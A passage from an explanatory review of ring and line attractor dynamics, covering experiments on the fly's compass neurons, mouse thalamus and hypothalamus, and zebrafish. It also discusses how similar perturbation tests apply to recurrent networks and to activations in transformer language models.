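A one-sided push also changes the ring's state with the least input. Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, modelled a ring of 25 neurons and calculated how much input each possible change of activity needed, measured as squared input summed over time. Rotating the bump needed the least. The most efficient input for rotating it excited neurons ahead of the bump and reduced the input to those behind. In the fly, the two populations of P-EN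 neurons provide balanced input at rest, and a turn strengthens one and weakens the other.

### Predictions and rival explanations

At least three other kinds of circuit could produce a bump that follows heading while the animal can see. In a feedforward copy, the neurons reproduce directional input from the senses and have no useful connections with one another. In a winner-take-all circuit, each of several separate groups of neurons excites itself and inhibits all the others equally, so the most active group silences the rest. The third possibility is memory within single cells, where each neuron maintains its own firing rate. The simplest versions of the four explanations have these consequences:

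| Test | Ring attractor | Feedforward copy | Winner-take-all | Memory within single cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show several cues at once | One bump | A bump for each cue | One active group | A bump for each cue |
| Remove all directional input | The bump persists | The bump disappears | The active group persists | The whole pattern persists |
| Wait in darkness | The bump drifts gradually and keeps its shape | No bump remains | Activity stays put or jumps | The pattern gradually loses its shape |
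| Distort the bump briefly | The shape recovers quickly | The shape recovers quickly | The shape recovers quickly | The distortion remains |
| Shift the bump slightly | The new position remains | It returns to the position the senses specify | It returns to the original group | The new position remains |
| Add a second bump briefly | One bump remains | The added bump disappears | One active group remains | Both bumps remain |

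Only the wait in darkness distinguishes the ring attractor from all three rival explanations. A winner-take-all circuit also has one persistent active region, but it can't hold positions between its groups of neurons. Neurons with their own memories can hold any position, but nothing corrects the shape of their joint activity or makes two bumps compete. More than one explanation can also be true at the same time. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that properties of individual neurons may help keep the fly's bump steady.

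Persistence means the bump survives the loss of directional input. The steady input, I, must stay on, because the activity dies away when J1 = 4, J0 = 2 and I = 0. A manipulation that removes this general excitation could therefore abolish the bump even in a working ring attractor.

The bump drifts because of the same property that lets the ring store any angle. Random fluctuations push the bump slightly to either side, and without a landmark nothing pushes it back. In noisy simulations by Noorman and colleagues, the variance of the bump's position eventually grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk. Vafidis, Owald and colleagues (2022), in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models*, simulated a fly turning in darkness and estimated a diffusion coefficient of 24.5 square degrees per second. If they used the usual definition, in which variance grows at twice the diffusion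 coefficient, the typical error would be about 22° after 10 seconds and 54° after a minute.

The cosine model can't sustain two bumps at once because its recurrent input has only one peak. Suppose one bump is at 0° and another, a third as strong, is at 90°. Their combined population vector points to 18°, so a single bump should form there. Equal bumps on opposite sides of the ring cancel in the population vector, so small fluctuations determine where the new bump forms.

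In a ring with narrower excitation, distant bumps would still compete through inhibition, but the surviving bump would stay close to where it started. Pisokas and colleagues distinguish models with local excitation and uniform inhibition from models in which inhibition varies sinusoidally around the ring. They report that Sung Soo Kim and colleagues, who manipulated the fly's compass directly in 2017, favoured the first kind.

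Another test is to change a cue suddenly. Ben-Yishai and colleagues simulated a visual edge that switched from 0° to 60°. Without directional connections between the neurons, activity faded at 0° and grew at 60°, while neurons that preferred 30° stayed silent. With strong connections and a weakly directional input, the bump instead travelled through the intermediate neurons, at a predicted 200 to 400° per second for one choice of parameters. But a strong enough cue could create a new bump directly even in a ring attractor, so a jump in activity wouldn't rule the model out.

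Predictions about pushing the bump are the most informative for testing whether a circuit maintains heading. Suppose the recorded neurons only copy a ring attractor elsewhere in the brain, as unit C copied B in the lamp-following animal. They would still show one bump that persisted in darkness and drifted gradually, but if an experimenter shifted the bump in these neurons alone, it would return to the position held by the other ring. If the neurons belong to the ring that holds the value, the shift should last unless a landmark corrects it or a partner circuit restores the old value.

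### The fine-tuning problem

The loop of resting positions exists because feedback exactly balances decay at every angle. This needs a perfectly symmetrical ring with infinitely many neurons, or very carefully chosen connections. The fly's circuit is far from infinite, and Pisokas and colleagues reduced it to eight repeating units. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence on exact balance the fine-tuning problem and cites, among others, Sebastian Seung's 1996 paper on how the brain keeps the eyes still.

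A ring of six neurons, 60° apart, shows what goes wrong. To find how strongly it feeds back a small shift, we square the sine of each active neuron's angle from the bump's centre, add the squares, and multiply by J1/6. With J1 = 6:

- If the centre is midway between two neurons, only those two are active, each 30° away. The feedback is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is less than the decay, so the bump returns after a small shift.
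- If the centre is on a neuron, that neuron and its two neighbours are active. The feedback is 0.75 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.5, and a small shift grows.

The continuous loop has broken into six resting positions with six unstable positions between them. Noorman and colleagues describe three consequences for a fly with such a compass. When the fly stopped turning, the bump would slide to the nearest resting position. A slow turn wouldn't move the bump past the next unstable position. During a fast turn, the bump would speed up and slow down as it went around the ring.

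They also found that a small network can avoid these problems. If J1 is 4 in the six-neuron ring, exactly three neurons are active wherever the bump is. Their squared sines always add up to 1.5, and 4/6 × 1.5 = 1, so the bump can rest anywhere. J1 values of 2.4 and 12 also work for six neurons. A network of N neurons has N − 3 such values in this model, so four neurons are enough for a continuous ring. But smaller rings need more precise tuning, because the range of J1 that keeps drift below a given speed is proportional to the number of neurons. Smaller rings are also less resistant to noise.

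Researchers don't know whether the fly's brain is tuned this precisely. Vafidis and colleagues propose that a young fly could learn the necessary connection strengths. In their model, visual input provides a target firing rate for each compass neuron, and the neuron adjusts its other connections until they predict that rate. After training, the simulated circuit could follow turns in the dark. They point out that nobody has tested young flies for this kind of learning.

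Uneven connections also break the loop. When Ságodi and colleagues added small random changes to every connection in a tuned six-neuron ring, the network had between 2 and 12 fixed points, alternately stable and unstable. But a closed loop of slowly changing states survived close to the original, and the network still moved onto it quickly after a disturbance. A theorem by Neil Fenichel guarantees this for small enough changes if the original network is smooth enough and attracts nearby states strongly.

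The network's memory is then imperfect but may be good enough. Ságodi and colleagues proved that the average error after time t is at most t times the highest speed along the loop. If that speed is half a degree per second, the average error after 10 seconds can't exceed 5°. They also trained artificial recurrent networks to track heading or remember a direction, and every solution contained a slow loop. Networks that performed equally well over the 256 time steps used in training could make very different errors later.

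This is a good defence of the model, but it makes being a ring attractor a matter of degree. The description is useful only if the bump drifts along the ring much more slowly than its distortions fade. The six-neuron ring with J1 = 6 fails this test, because the bump covers 63% of the distance to a resting position in only 2τ.

A related problem is that individual neurons in mammalian recordings appear to lack the symmetry that the models require. In *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits*, Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025) ask how individually disordered neurons can produce orderly collective dynamics.

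### What a theory adds to a causal claim

Almost any response to stimulating the compass neurons would seem to confirm that they affect heading. The ring attractor model makes a prediction that is much easier to disprove. In the example above, a burst of activity at 90° should leave one bump of normal shape at 7.3°. If two bumps remained, or the bump returned to 0° in darkness, that version of the model would be wrong, even though the stimulation had changed the neurons' activity.

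Some claims about AI models are equally specific. Feucht and colleagues' account of month arithmetic implied that a sum copied from "6+8=" should make the model answer February. In many other cases, a researcher reports, for example, that a probe can decode politeness at some layer, or that adding a vector there makes the output more polite, without proposing what later layers compute from that state. Such claims don't determine how large the change should be or which other outputs should stay the same.

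Researchers could test the circle of weekdays more strictly. If a model uses only the angle on the circle, moving Friday's activation two steps around it should shift the answer by two days, and moving it outward at the same angle should leave the answer unchanged.

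## Attractor dynamics: persistence, drift and recovery as evidence

A ring attractor should keep its bump when directional input disappears, and sleep is a natural test of this. A sleeping animal sees no landmarks and barely moves its head, so its senses provide almost no information about direction. If its head-direction cells still act as a ring, the organisation must come from inside the brain.

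### Sleeping mice and motionless fish

In 2015, researchers at New York University reported recordings from seven mice that searched for food in an open box and also slept for about five hours. The electrodes were in the anterodorsal thalamus, which sends head-direction signals to the cortex. Three of the mice also had electrodes in the postsubiculum, where Taube and colleagues had studied head-direction cells in rats.

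In waking mice, cells with preferred directions less than 60° apart tended to fire together, and cells further apart tended to fire at different times. Both tendencies persisted in sleep, so the researchers could decode a direction from the sleeping brain. The decoded direction moved at about the same speed as in waking during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, and about ten times faster during slow-wave sleep.

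A 2019 reanalysis recovered a ring from the thalamic recordings without using the measured head directions. If 20 cells are recorded, their firing rates at any moment define a point in a 20-dimensional space. The analysts placed a ball around each point and gradually enlarged the balls until they joined up. A hole that stays open over a wide range of ball sizes suggests the points lie around a loop. The waking data had one such hole, and position around the loop closely matched the mouse's head direction. The loop was almost identical in REM sleep. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found a ring in both states, using published recordings from the same two brain regions.

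The decoded direction drifted in REM sleep as the model predicts. Its variance grew in proportion to time, by 1.1 square radians per second in one mouse, or a typical change of about 42° in half a second. This was 20 to 50 times faster than in a model ring where each neuron had its own independent noise. Independent noise mostly distorts the bump and hardly moves it, so the drift probably came from an input that moved the whole bump, as the turning signal does in a waking animal.

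The evidence for recovery is weaker. Activity that strayed from the ring tended to move back towards it, but cells that merely copied a ring's activity could give the same result. A chance burst of firing in one cell would move the recorded state off the ring, and the state would return when the burst ended a moment later.

Awake fish provide a similar test. Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, imaged 31 larvae with their heads fixed in gel and their tails free to move. They found a bump in a ring of inhibitory neurons in the hindbrain, typically 74 neurons per fish. A left or right swim moved the bump by about 47° over the next ten seconds, similar to the turn a freely swimming larva makes. Between swims, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds.

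The fish's heads never turned, so their balance organs can't have moved the bump. Visual feedback wasn't necessary, since the bump followed the swims equally well when the scene did not respond to them. Petrucco and colleagues conclude that copies of the fish's own swimming commands probably drive the bump. They estimated where each fish would have been heading by adding up its attempted turns. The median correlation between this heading and the bump's position was −0.72. It is negative because the bump rotates in the opposite direction to the fish.

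### A ring can come from upstream

The findings in fish and sleeping mice do not show that the recorded cells sustain the ring, because cells that copied the activity of a ring attractor elsewhere would give the same results.

The mouse recordings suggest that some copying takes place. Thalamic firing predicted postsubicular firing better than the reverse. The researchers found signs of a direct connection from thalamus to postsubiculum in 4.45% of the 6,960 pairs they tested, and in the opposite direction in 0.35%. The thalamic cells may not sustain the ring by themselves either, because they don't excite one another. They could interact through nearby inhibitory neurons or through the cortex, or they could receive the ring from a region upstream. The 2015 and 2019 analyses left this open.

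Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) point out in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that a ring of activity is not enough to identify the circuit that produces it. Models with local excitation between head-direction cells can produce nearly the same dynamics as models that rely on patterned inhibition between head-direction cells and rotation cells. They conclude that the circuit mechanism in rodents is still unknown.

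The evidence is stronger in zebrafish because Petrucco and colleagues also traced neurons of this type in electron microscope images. All 19 neurons they reconstructed were well placed to inhibit neurons on the opposite side of the ring, as a ring attractor requires. But the images came from a different fish than the activity recordings, and they did not disturb the bump to see whether it would recover.

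### Pushing activity along a line in the mouse hypothalamus

An intervention is needed to show that the recorded cells themselves hold the value. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair et al., 2024) reports interventions in a part of the hypothalamus that helps to control aggression in male mice. The experiments tested for a line attractor, a network whose stable states form a line instead of a loop. Such a network could, for example, store how aroused an animal is, with higher arousal further along the line. If the network is a line attractor, activity pushed along the line should stay near its new position, while activity pushed off the line should return to it.

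The microscope required each mouse's head to stay fixed, so the mice couldn't fight. They watched another mouse attack an intruder, which activates many of the same neurons as fighting. Vinograd and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the recordings and found two main patterns of activity, one that changed slowly and one that faded quickly. The slow pattern corresponded to position along the proposed line. For each pattern, the researchers chose five neurons that contributed strongly to it.

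They then removed the other mice and stimulated the chosen neurons with a laser, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. A light-sensitive protein in the neurons made them fire when the laser hit them.

- In eight mice, they stimulated the five neurons from the slow pattern. Activity rose with each pulse and then fell slowly, without returning to its starting level before the next one. The steps added up until the third pulse, after which the activity stopped climbing.
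- In seven mice, they stimulated the five neurons from the fast pattern. Activity rose during each pulse and returned to its starting level afterwards.

In a further test, the experimenters moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. It returned to its new position on the line, not the original one. This is good evidence for a line of resting positions, since a network with a single resting state would have gone back to where it began.

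The results also count against the idea that these neurons only copy a value held elsewhere, because their activity should then have dropped back soon after the laser was turned off. They count against memory within single cells too, because untargeted slow-pattern neurons showed the same stepwise rise, even when the researchers excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target. However, the stimulated neurons might have excited another region that sent activity back, so the circuit that maintains the value includes these neurons but may extend beyond the hypothalamus.

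Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated slow-pattern neurons one at a time and measured the response in the others. In mice with stronger responses, activity along the line had decayed more slowly while the animal watched the fight. The strength of the connections accounted for 87% of the variation in decay time, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight mice.

Simulations by Vinograd and colleagues suggest how such a circuit might avoid the fine-tuning problem. In a simple model, a network's activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − w), where τ is how long the effect of a single input lasts and w is the fraction of its activity that the network feeds back to itself. The mice's time constants were roughly 50 to 200 seconds. Reaching 100 seconds requires a w of 0.999 with ordinary fast connections (τ = 0.1 s), but only 0.8 with slow chemical signals (τ = 20 s).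 The simulations could match the data only with slow signals.

### Recurrent networks

The same test works on artificial recurrent networks, and researchers can do it by calculation. Let h(t) be the list of all the network's unit activities at step t, and let u be an input that stays constant. The network applies the same function at every step:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u)

A fixed point is a state h* that doesn't change, so F(h*, u) = h*. To find one, a computer searches for states where the difference between F(h, u) and h is as small as possible. The researcher then calculates the Jacobian, J, a table of how strongly a small change in each unit affects every unit one step later. A small push δ away from the fixed point develops approximately as

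δ(t+1) = J δ(t).

In certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only rescales the push, by a factor called the eigenvalue. A push along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at every step. With an eigenvalue of 0.99 it takes about 100 steps to fall to 37%, and with an eigenvalue of 1 it lasts indefinitely. Here is a network of two units:

h₁(t+1) = 0.75 h₁(t) + 0.25 h₂(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.25 h₁(t) + 0.75 h₂(t)

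Every state with h₁ = h₂ is a fixed point, so the network has a line attractor. The eigenvalue is 1 along the line, where both units change equally, and 0.5 across it, where they change by opposite amounts. If we start at (0, 0) and raise the first unit by 1, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), then to (0.625, 0.375), and settles at (0.5, 0.5), keeping only the part of the push that lay along the line.

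In continuous time, as in the ring equation, a lasting push has an eigenvalue of 0 and a fading one has a negative eigenvalue. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the criterion for a continuous attractor, with eigenvalues of zero for directions along the manifold and eigenvalues with negative real parts for all other directions. The ring in the previous section meets this criterion.

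In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge whether reviews were favourable. They applied this kind of analysis and found an approximate line attractor, along which positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions. Christopher Cueva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track heading from turning speed. Some units came to resemble the fly's compass neurons, and others resembled the neurons that shift the bump of activity.

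An unrecorded region could be supplying the value in the mouse thalamus, but not here, because h includes everything the network carries from one step to the next. But the Jacobian describes only how the network responds to small pushes, and the fixed points depend on the chosen input, whereas a network reading a review receives a new word at every step.

### Small pushes across a transformer's layers

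Most language models are transformers, which use different weights in each layer instead of repeating the same update, so a token's vector has no time steps over which to settle. The closest idea is *iterative inference*, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that successive layers gradually refine the same representation. If so, one might treat depth as a stand-in for time and check whether later layers correct a push to the vector.

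However, persistence means something different here. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives:

x(next layer) = x + f(x)

If a transformer layer doesn't respond to a push, the push passes through unchanged, whereas activity in the brain soon dies away unless something sustains it. So a push that lasts through the layers isn't evidence that the model maintains the value. Seeing the push shrink is more informative, because some layer must have added an output that opposed it.

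Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such damping in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activation from the first prompt, A, with a mixture:

A + α(B − A)

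Here B is the activation from the second prompt, and α runs from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the vector after the last layer hardly moved from its original value at first as α increased, then jumped near the middle of the range and levelled off. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models. Before training, the curves were close to straight lines, so the models must have learned this insensitivity.

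Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. These resemble the separate resting states of a winner-take-all circuit more than they resemble a ring attractor, which would hold intermediate positions. But flat parts can appear without any settling. For example, the output of a single unit that computes tanh(10(α − 0.5)) changes by only 0.005 as α goes from 0 to 0.2, and by 1.5 as α goes from 0.4 to 0.6.

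In a ring attractor, the effect of a push depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for something similar in six language models. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction at an early layer and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect. They then compared directions that might represent features with mixtures of two such directions. The direction for gender, for example, was the average difference between the activations for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

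They summarised the results with an exponent, p. Suppose that a push of size 1 along either direction is just enough to produce a large effect. An equal mixture of the two then needs a push of size

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

If p = 2, the mixture needs the same push as the pure directions. If p is very large, it needs one 41% bigger. These are their averages for the model Gemma-2-9B, with the extra push that each implies:

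| Directions | Mean p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 6% |
| Most active directions in a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into simpler parts | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions selected for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | Under 1% |

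The models respond differently to the meaningful directions, and the result for matched prompts held in all six models. But the difference is small compared with that in the hypothalamus, where the effect of only one of the two pushes lasted. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the difference in the models as a sign that they correct interference between features. They also suggest other explanations, including a general robustness learned in training and a tendency for later layers to return activations to a manifold.

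Two other studies tracked how a perturbation changes from layer to layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after researchers added a vector to an activation, the component along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers. The angle between the original and altered activations also shrank, but this is weaker evidence that the model corrected the change, because the angle also shrinks if the original activation simply grows. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 2 turns it by about 27°. If later layers lengthen the original activation to 10 and leave the added vector unchanged, the angle falls to about 6° without any correction.

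*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to new positions at several depths. Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back relatively close to their usual path. Those moved at the start or at layer 31, the second-to-last, often ended far from it. At layer 31, hardly any processing remained that could have corrected them.

### States that last across generated text

A language model has something like time when it generates text, because it runs again for each new token. The text so far and the vectors that attention heads computed for earlier tokens carry over from one run to the next. If an experimenter changes one of these stored vectors, the change lasts as long as the token remains in use. But the model doesn't update the stored vector, so an error in it persists without the recovery that an attractor would provide.

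*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) argues that generation has attractor dynamics. The researchers intervened on a model's activations at individual steps while it produced a correct or false answer. A single intervention turned a false answer into a correct one at most 29.2% of the time, but turned a correct answer into a false one 58 to 67% of the time. Recovery from a false answer required interventions over several steps. The paper takes this to mean that false answers lie in a deep basin of attraction, a set of states from which the model keeps returning to the same outcome.

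The generated text could explain much of this. Once the model has written a wrong word, every later step takes that word as input, and replacing one activation does not remove it. The paper's definition of the dynamics includes feedback from generated tokens, so the basin, if it exists, is a property of the model and its text together. To separate the two, researchers could change an activation while keeping the text fixed, and check whether the change still affects later steps.

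*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports nearly the opposite behaviour in models that write out their reasoning: signs of deterministic chaos, in which tiny differences grow. One measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, defined by

distance after t steps ≈ initial distance × e^(λt).

A positive λ means that nearby states separate exponentially. This can be compatible with damping across layers, because a small push may disappear in most runs but occasionally change which token the model writes, and all the later text can then diverge.

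### Holding a value and using it

Even clear attractor dynamics don't show that a later stage uses the stored value. Suppose a later stage receives h₁ − h₂ from the two-unit network. After a push to the first unit, this difference shrinks to zero, even though each unit keeps half of the push. A stage that receives h₁ + h₂ would respond to the stored value. The network's fixed points and eigenvalues are the same in both cases.

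The hypothalamic experiment did not show that activity along the line affects behaviour. Vinograd and colleagues saw no obvious change in the mice's behaviour when they stimulated either group of neurons. Earlier researchers had provoked aggression by reactivating neurons that respond when a mouse watches a fight, but those may not be the neurons that form the line. To test readout, researchers could push the activity different distances along the line in a freely moving mouse and check whether its aggression increased with the distance.

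A system can also use a value without maintaining it, as Huang and Chang's counting model did with the information in its object tokens. A transformer without an attractor could read a weekday from one layer, use it in the next and then overwrite it.

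## Moving the fly's compass by hand

If the fly's E-PG neurons store its heading, a new heading that an experimenter writes into them should stay there. If the fly steers by that heading, it should also turn to correct the resulting error. Researchers have tested these predictions in separate experiments, using different ways of moving the bump.

### Writing a heading with light

Kim, Rouault and colleagues wrote artificial headings into the E-PG neurons of flying flies (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017). They held each fly's head and body still and left its wings free to beat. A camera measured how far each wing swung, and the difference between the two wings rotated the scene on a surrounding display, as if the fly were turning.

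The E-PG neurons contained a fluorescent protein that showed their activity and a light-sensitive protein that made them fire. A single laser excited both proteins as it scanned back and forth across the ring. On each backward sweep, the laser was weak (3 milliwatts) and was used only to measure the neurons' brightness. On each forward sweep, it stayed off except over one chosen spot, where it rose to 80 milliwatts to make the neurons there fire.

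At the start of a trial, a bright bar gave the fly a landmark. The researchers then turned off the bar and aimed a laser at one of eight positions on the ring for about a second. A new bump grew there while the old one faded away. When the laser stopped, the new bump settled at the size that a visual scene normally produces. It then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. In flies without the light-sensitive protein, the same laser did not move the bump.

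The bump stayed in its new position for several seconds after the light stopped. The light-sensitive protein switches off slowly, but that could have held the bump there for only about half a second. If the E-PG neurons only copied a ring elsewhere in the brain, as unit C copied B in the lamp-following animal, the bump should then have returned to its old position. The E-PG neurons must therefore help to hold the heading. They needn't hold it alone, because they appear to excite the P-EN neurons, which excite them in turn, so a heading imposed on one population would soon spread to the other.

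The loss of the old bump is also evidence against memory within single cells, which would have left both bumps in place. But the new bump might have erased the old one indirectly, by blocking the sensory input to other E-PG neurons. Kim and colleagues tested this by lighting two spots at once, keeping one light at a fixed power and gradually increasing the other. Above a certain power, the stronger light always suppressed the bump at the other spot. Since that bump depended on the laser, a loss of sensory input could not easily explain its disappearance.

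A winner-take-all circuit would also have replaced the old bump with the new one, but the new bump should then have stayed in place or jumped in darkness. In most trials it moved gradually, as in a ring attractor. The fly's turning probably didn't cause this movement, because in these tethered flying flies the bump's movements in darkness were on average unrelated to the fly's turns. This may be because the flies lacked normal feedback from their halteres, the small organs that sense rotation in flight.

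The drift analysis left out trials in which the bump disappeared and trials with more than one bump just after the light stopped. It therefore shows how the bump drifts after a heading has been set successfully, but not how often the method fails.

### Local or global connections

These results fit both the cosine model and what Kim and colleagues call the local model, which combines excitation between near neighbours with uniform inhibition.

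The two models make different predictions about how hard it is to start a new bump far from the old one. In the cosine ring with J1 = 4, J0 = 2 and I = 1, the total input to a neuron at an angle θ from the bump is

1.57 cos θ.

A neuron 90° from the bump receives no net input and is on the verge of firing. A neuron 180° away receives −1.57, so it can't fire until an outside input offsets that amount, which is as large as the bump's peak. Making the bump jump 180° should therefore take a stronger light than making it jump 90°. In the local model, the same light should be enough for both.

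Kim and colleagues lit a 22.5°-wide wedge of the ring for two to three seconds to hold the bump there. They then switched the light to another wedge, either 90° or 180° away, and adjusted its power from trial to trial to find the minimum that made the bump jump. The minimum power did not differ significantly between the two distances (p = 0.10). They also found no significant differences in a further experiment with distances of 90°, 135° and 180°.

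On its own, this is weak evidence for the local model, because an experiment on about ten flies can easily miss a real difference. A second test is how much stimulation a jump requires. The cosine model predicted that the input would have to raise the new bump to more than twice its natural height. In the flies, less was enough, as the local model predicted. Kim and colleagues also simulated many models between these two extremes, and the bump jumped in response to such a weak, narrow input only in models with narrow connections.

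Sudden movements of the visible bar were less informative. The bump sometimes slid to its new position and sometimes jumped, and it jumped more often when the bar moved farther. The local model reproduced the proportions of slides and jumps more easily, but the cosine model could also reproduce them under different assumptions about the visual input.

### What the flying flies did

Kim and colleagues report that replacing the bump did not significantly disturb the flies' behaviour. Their main experiments therefore show that the circuit maintains a heading, but not that later stages read it out.

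In a separate test, the researchers left the bar in view, under the fly's control, and lit the ring for 2.5 seconds. This time, the flies turned significantly more than during periods without stimulation (47 trials with stimulation and 98 without, in ten flies). The amount of turning varied more after larger shifts of the bump, but the researchers don't report that the turns had the right size and direction to undo those shifts. The comparison periods had no laser stimulation, so the flies might also have been responding to the laser itself.

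This was also a poor task for detecting readout, because flies can keep a stripe in front of them without their compass neurons. A better task would require the fly to remember a direction.

### The cells that move the bump

The bump can also be moved through the P-EN neurons, which normally shift it when the fly turns. P-EN neurons from the two sides of the brain send branches to separate structures, the left and right noduli, so Turner-Evans and colleagues could compare the two groups there. In ten flies walking in the dark, the difference in activity between the noduli had an average correlation of 0.65 with turning speed. Forward speed had little effect.

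Recordings from 12 single neurons showed the same pattern. A typical cell fired about 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in its preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. The changes on the two sides of the brain balanced, so the total activity stayed roughly constant while the fly walked.

The P-EN neurons also responded to heading, so each one fired most when the fly turned in a particular direction while facing a particular way. Unlike the rotation cells in the model by Skaggs and colleagues, they still responded weakly to turning when the fly faced away from their preferred heading, and to heading when the fly turned in the opposite direction.

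P-EN spikes came on average 123 milliseconds after the turn reached its peak speed. This delay suggests that the neurons signal a turn already under way to the compass rather than command the turn. But timing can't show that they move the bump. In 2017, Jonathan Green and colleagues stimulated P-EN neurons and found that the E-PG bump shifted in a predictable way. Researchers could then use the same neurons to create a false heading in a walking fly.

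### A false heading and a corrective turn

Walking flies often hold a straight course at an arbitrary angle to a landmark for hundreds of body lengths. In 2019, Green and colleagues briefly stimulated P-EN neurons in flies doing this. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been.

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, repeated the experiment while recording from a neuron that helps steer the legs. They gave one type of P-EN neuron a receptor for ATP, then puffed ATP onto these neurons through a fine glass pipette for 50 to 100 milliseconds. This made the E-PG bump jump as though the fly had turned.

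The direction of the jump should determine which way the fly turns. Seen from behind the brain, the bump moves clockwise when the fly turns left. If a puff moves the bump clockwise, the compass indicates a left turn that never happened. A fly trying to hold its course should then turn right, which would also move the bump back.

Rayshubskiy and colleagues found that the bump returned to its original position in 40% of trials. They counted a return if the bump stayed within 22.5° of that position for at least half a second. As predicted, the flies generally turned right after clockwise jumps and left after counterclockwise jumps, based on 18 clockwise and 35 counterclockwise jumps from four flies.

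The return rate is weak evidence by itself. In control flies whose P-EN neurons lacked the receptor, a puff rarely preceded a jump, but when the bump jumped, it returned 35% of the time. Rayshubskiy and colleagues point out that flies should also correct errors that arise without stimulation. This explanation is plausible, but it means a 40% return rate doesn't show that the false heading caused the turns.

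The direction of the turns is more informative, although the choice of trials weakens this evidence too. The researchers measured the turns only on trials where the bump returned. Because the bump normally follows the fly's turning, it usually returns by the shorter route only if the fly turns in the corrective direction. On these trials, even a fly that turned at random would tend to appear to correct itself. A stricter analysis would predict the turn from the jump on every trial, including those where the bump never returned.

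The puffs also acted directly on the P-EN neurons, not the E-PG neurons. P-EN neurons might affect steering by some other route, so the bump's jump and the fly's turn could be separate effects of the puff. But in each experiment the bump tended to jump to the same place, so it moved clockwise or counterclockwise depending on where it started. If the stimulated neurons had driven the legs by a fixed route, the fly should have turned the same way on every trial.

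The corrective turn usually came 1 to 1.5 seconds after the jump, which also makes a direct effect less likely. But this delay varied more than in Green and colleagues' experiment, and a long, variable delay leaves more time for other influences on the fly's turning.

### Recording from a steering neuron

Rayshubskiy and colleagues recorded DNa02, a neuron that carries signals from the brain to the part of the nervous system that controls the legs. The fly has one on each side. In four flies, they recorded both and found that turning speed rose almost linearly with the difference between the two neurons' firing rates. The fly turned toward the side of the more active neuron about 150 milliseconds after the neurons' activity changed.

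In the compass experiment, the experimenters recorded only the left DNa02 neuron. It often fired a burst of spikes just before a left turn that brought the bump back. When a right turn brought the bump back instead, the neuron's firing did not increase. Stronger firing preceded larger corrective turns, and in one fly the firing rate accounted for 51% of the variation in turning from trial to trial.

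The DNa02 neurons in these flies also carried the ATP receptor, so ATP leaking onto them could have caused the turns directly. Dye in the pipette showed that the puff stayed in the intended area. In the first half-second after the puff, while the bump was jumping, the voltage of DNa02 changed by only 0.12 millivolts on average, compared with 0.14 in the control flies. The burst came later and depended on which way the fly was about to turn.

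DNa02 also fires before turns with other causes, so a burst doesn't prove that the compass caused the turn. In other experiments, Rayshubskiy and colleagues used light to activate either smell-sensing or heat-sensing neurons in one antenna. Flies turned toward the artificial smell and away from the artificial heat. In both cases DNa02 was more active on the side the fly turned toward, so its activity matched the direction of the turn rather than the side of the stimulus.

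DNa02 also responded to the artificial smell when the fly was standing still. Its firing changed about as much as in a walking fly, even though the fly made no detectable turn. An experimenter who watched only the legs would have wrongly concluded that the signal had not reached the steering system. Similarly, a false heading could reach the steering system without producing a turn.

The opposite test, stimulating DNa02 on one side, caused only a small average turn toward that side. DNa02 is one of many neurons that steer the fly, so its activity can indicate that a steering command has formed even though other neurons also carry commands to the legs.

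### Writing a goal instead of a heading

*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* reports experiments on the FC2 neurons, the proposed source of the goal that the fly compares with its heading. Like the E-PG neurons, they have a bump of activity, but it moves from side to side across a structure called the fan-shaped body.

To separate the heading from the goal, the researchers suddenly rotated the landmark by 90° while flies held a straight course. They examined trials in which the fly later returned to its original course, because in those trials its goal had presumably stayed the same. The E-PG bump moved by about 90° on average, while the FC2 bump stayed close to its original position.

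The researchers then used light to set the fly's goal, stimulating FC2 neurons at two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The full width corresponds to 360°, so the two goals should have been roughly 180° apart. From the exact positions of the light, the researchers predicted 173°. As the light alternated between the two places, the flies alternated between two headings 166° apart on average.

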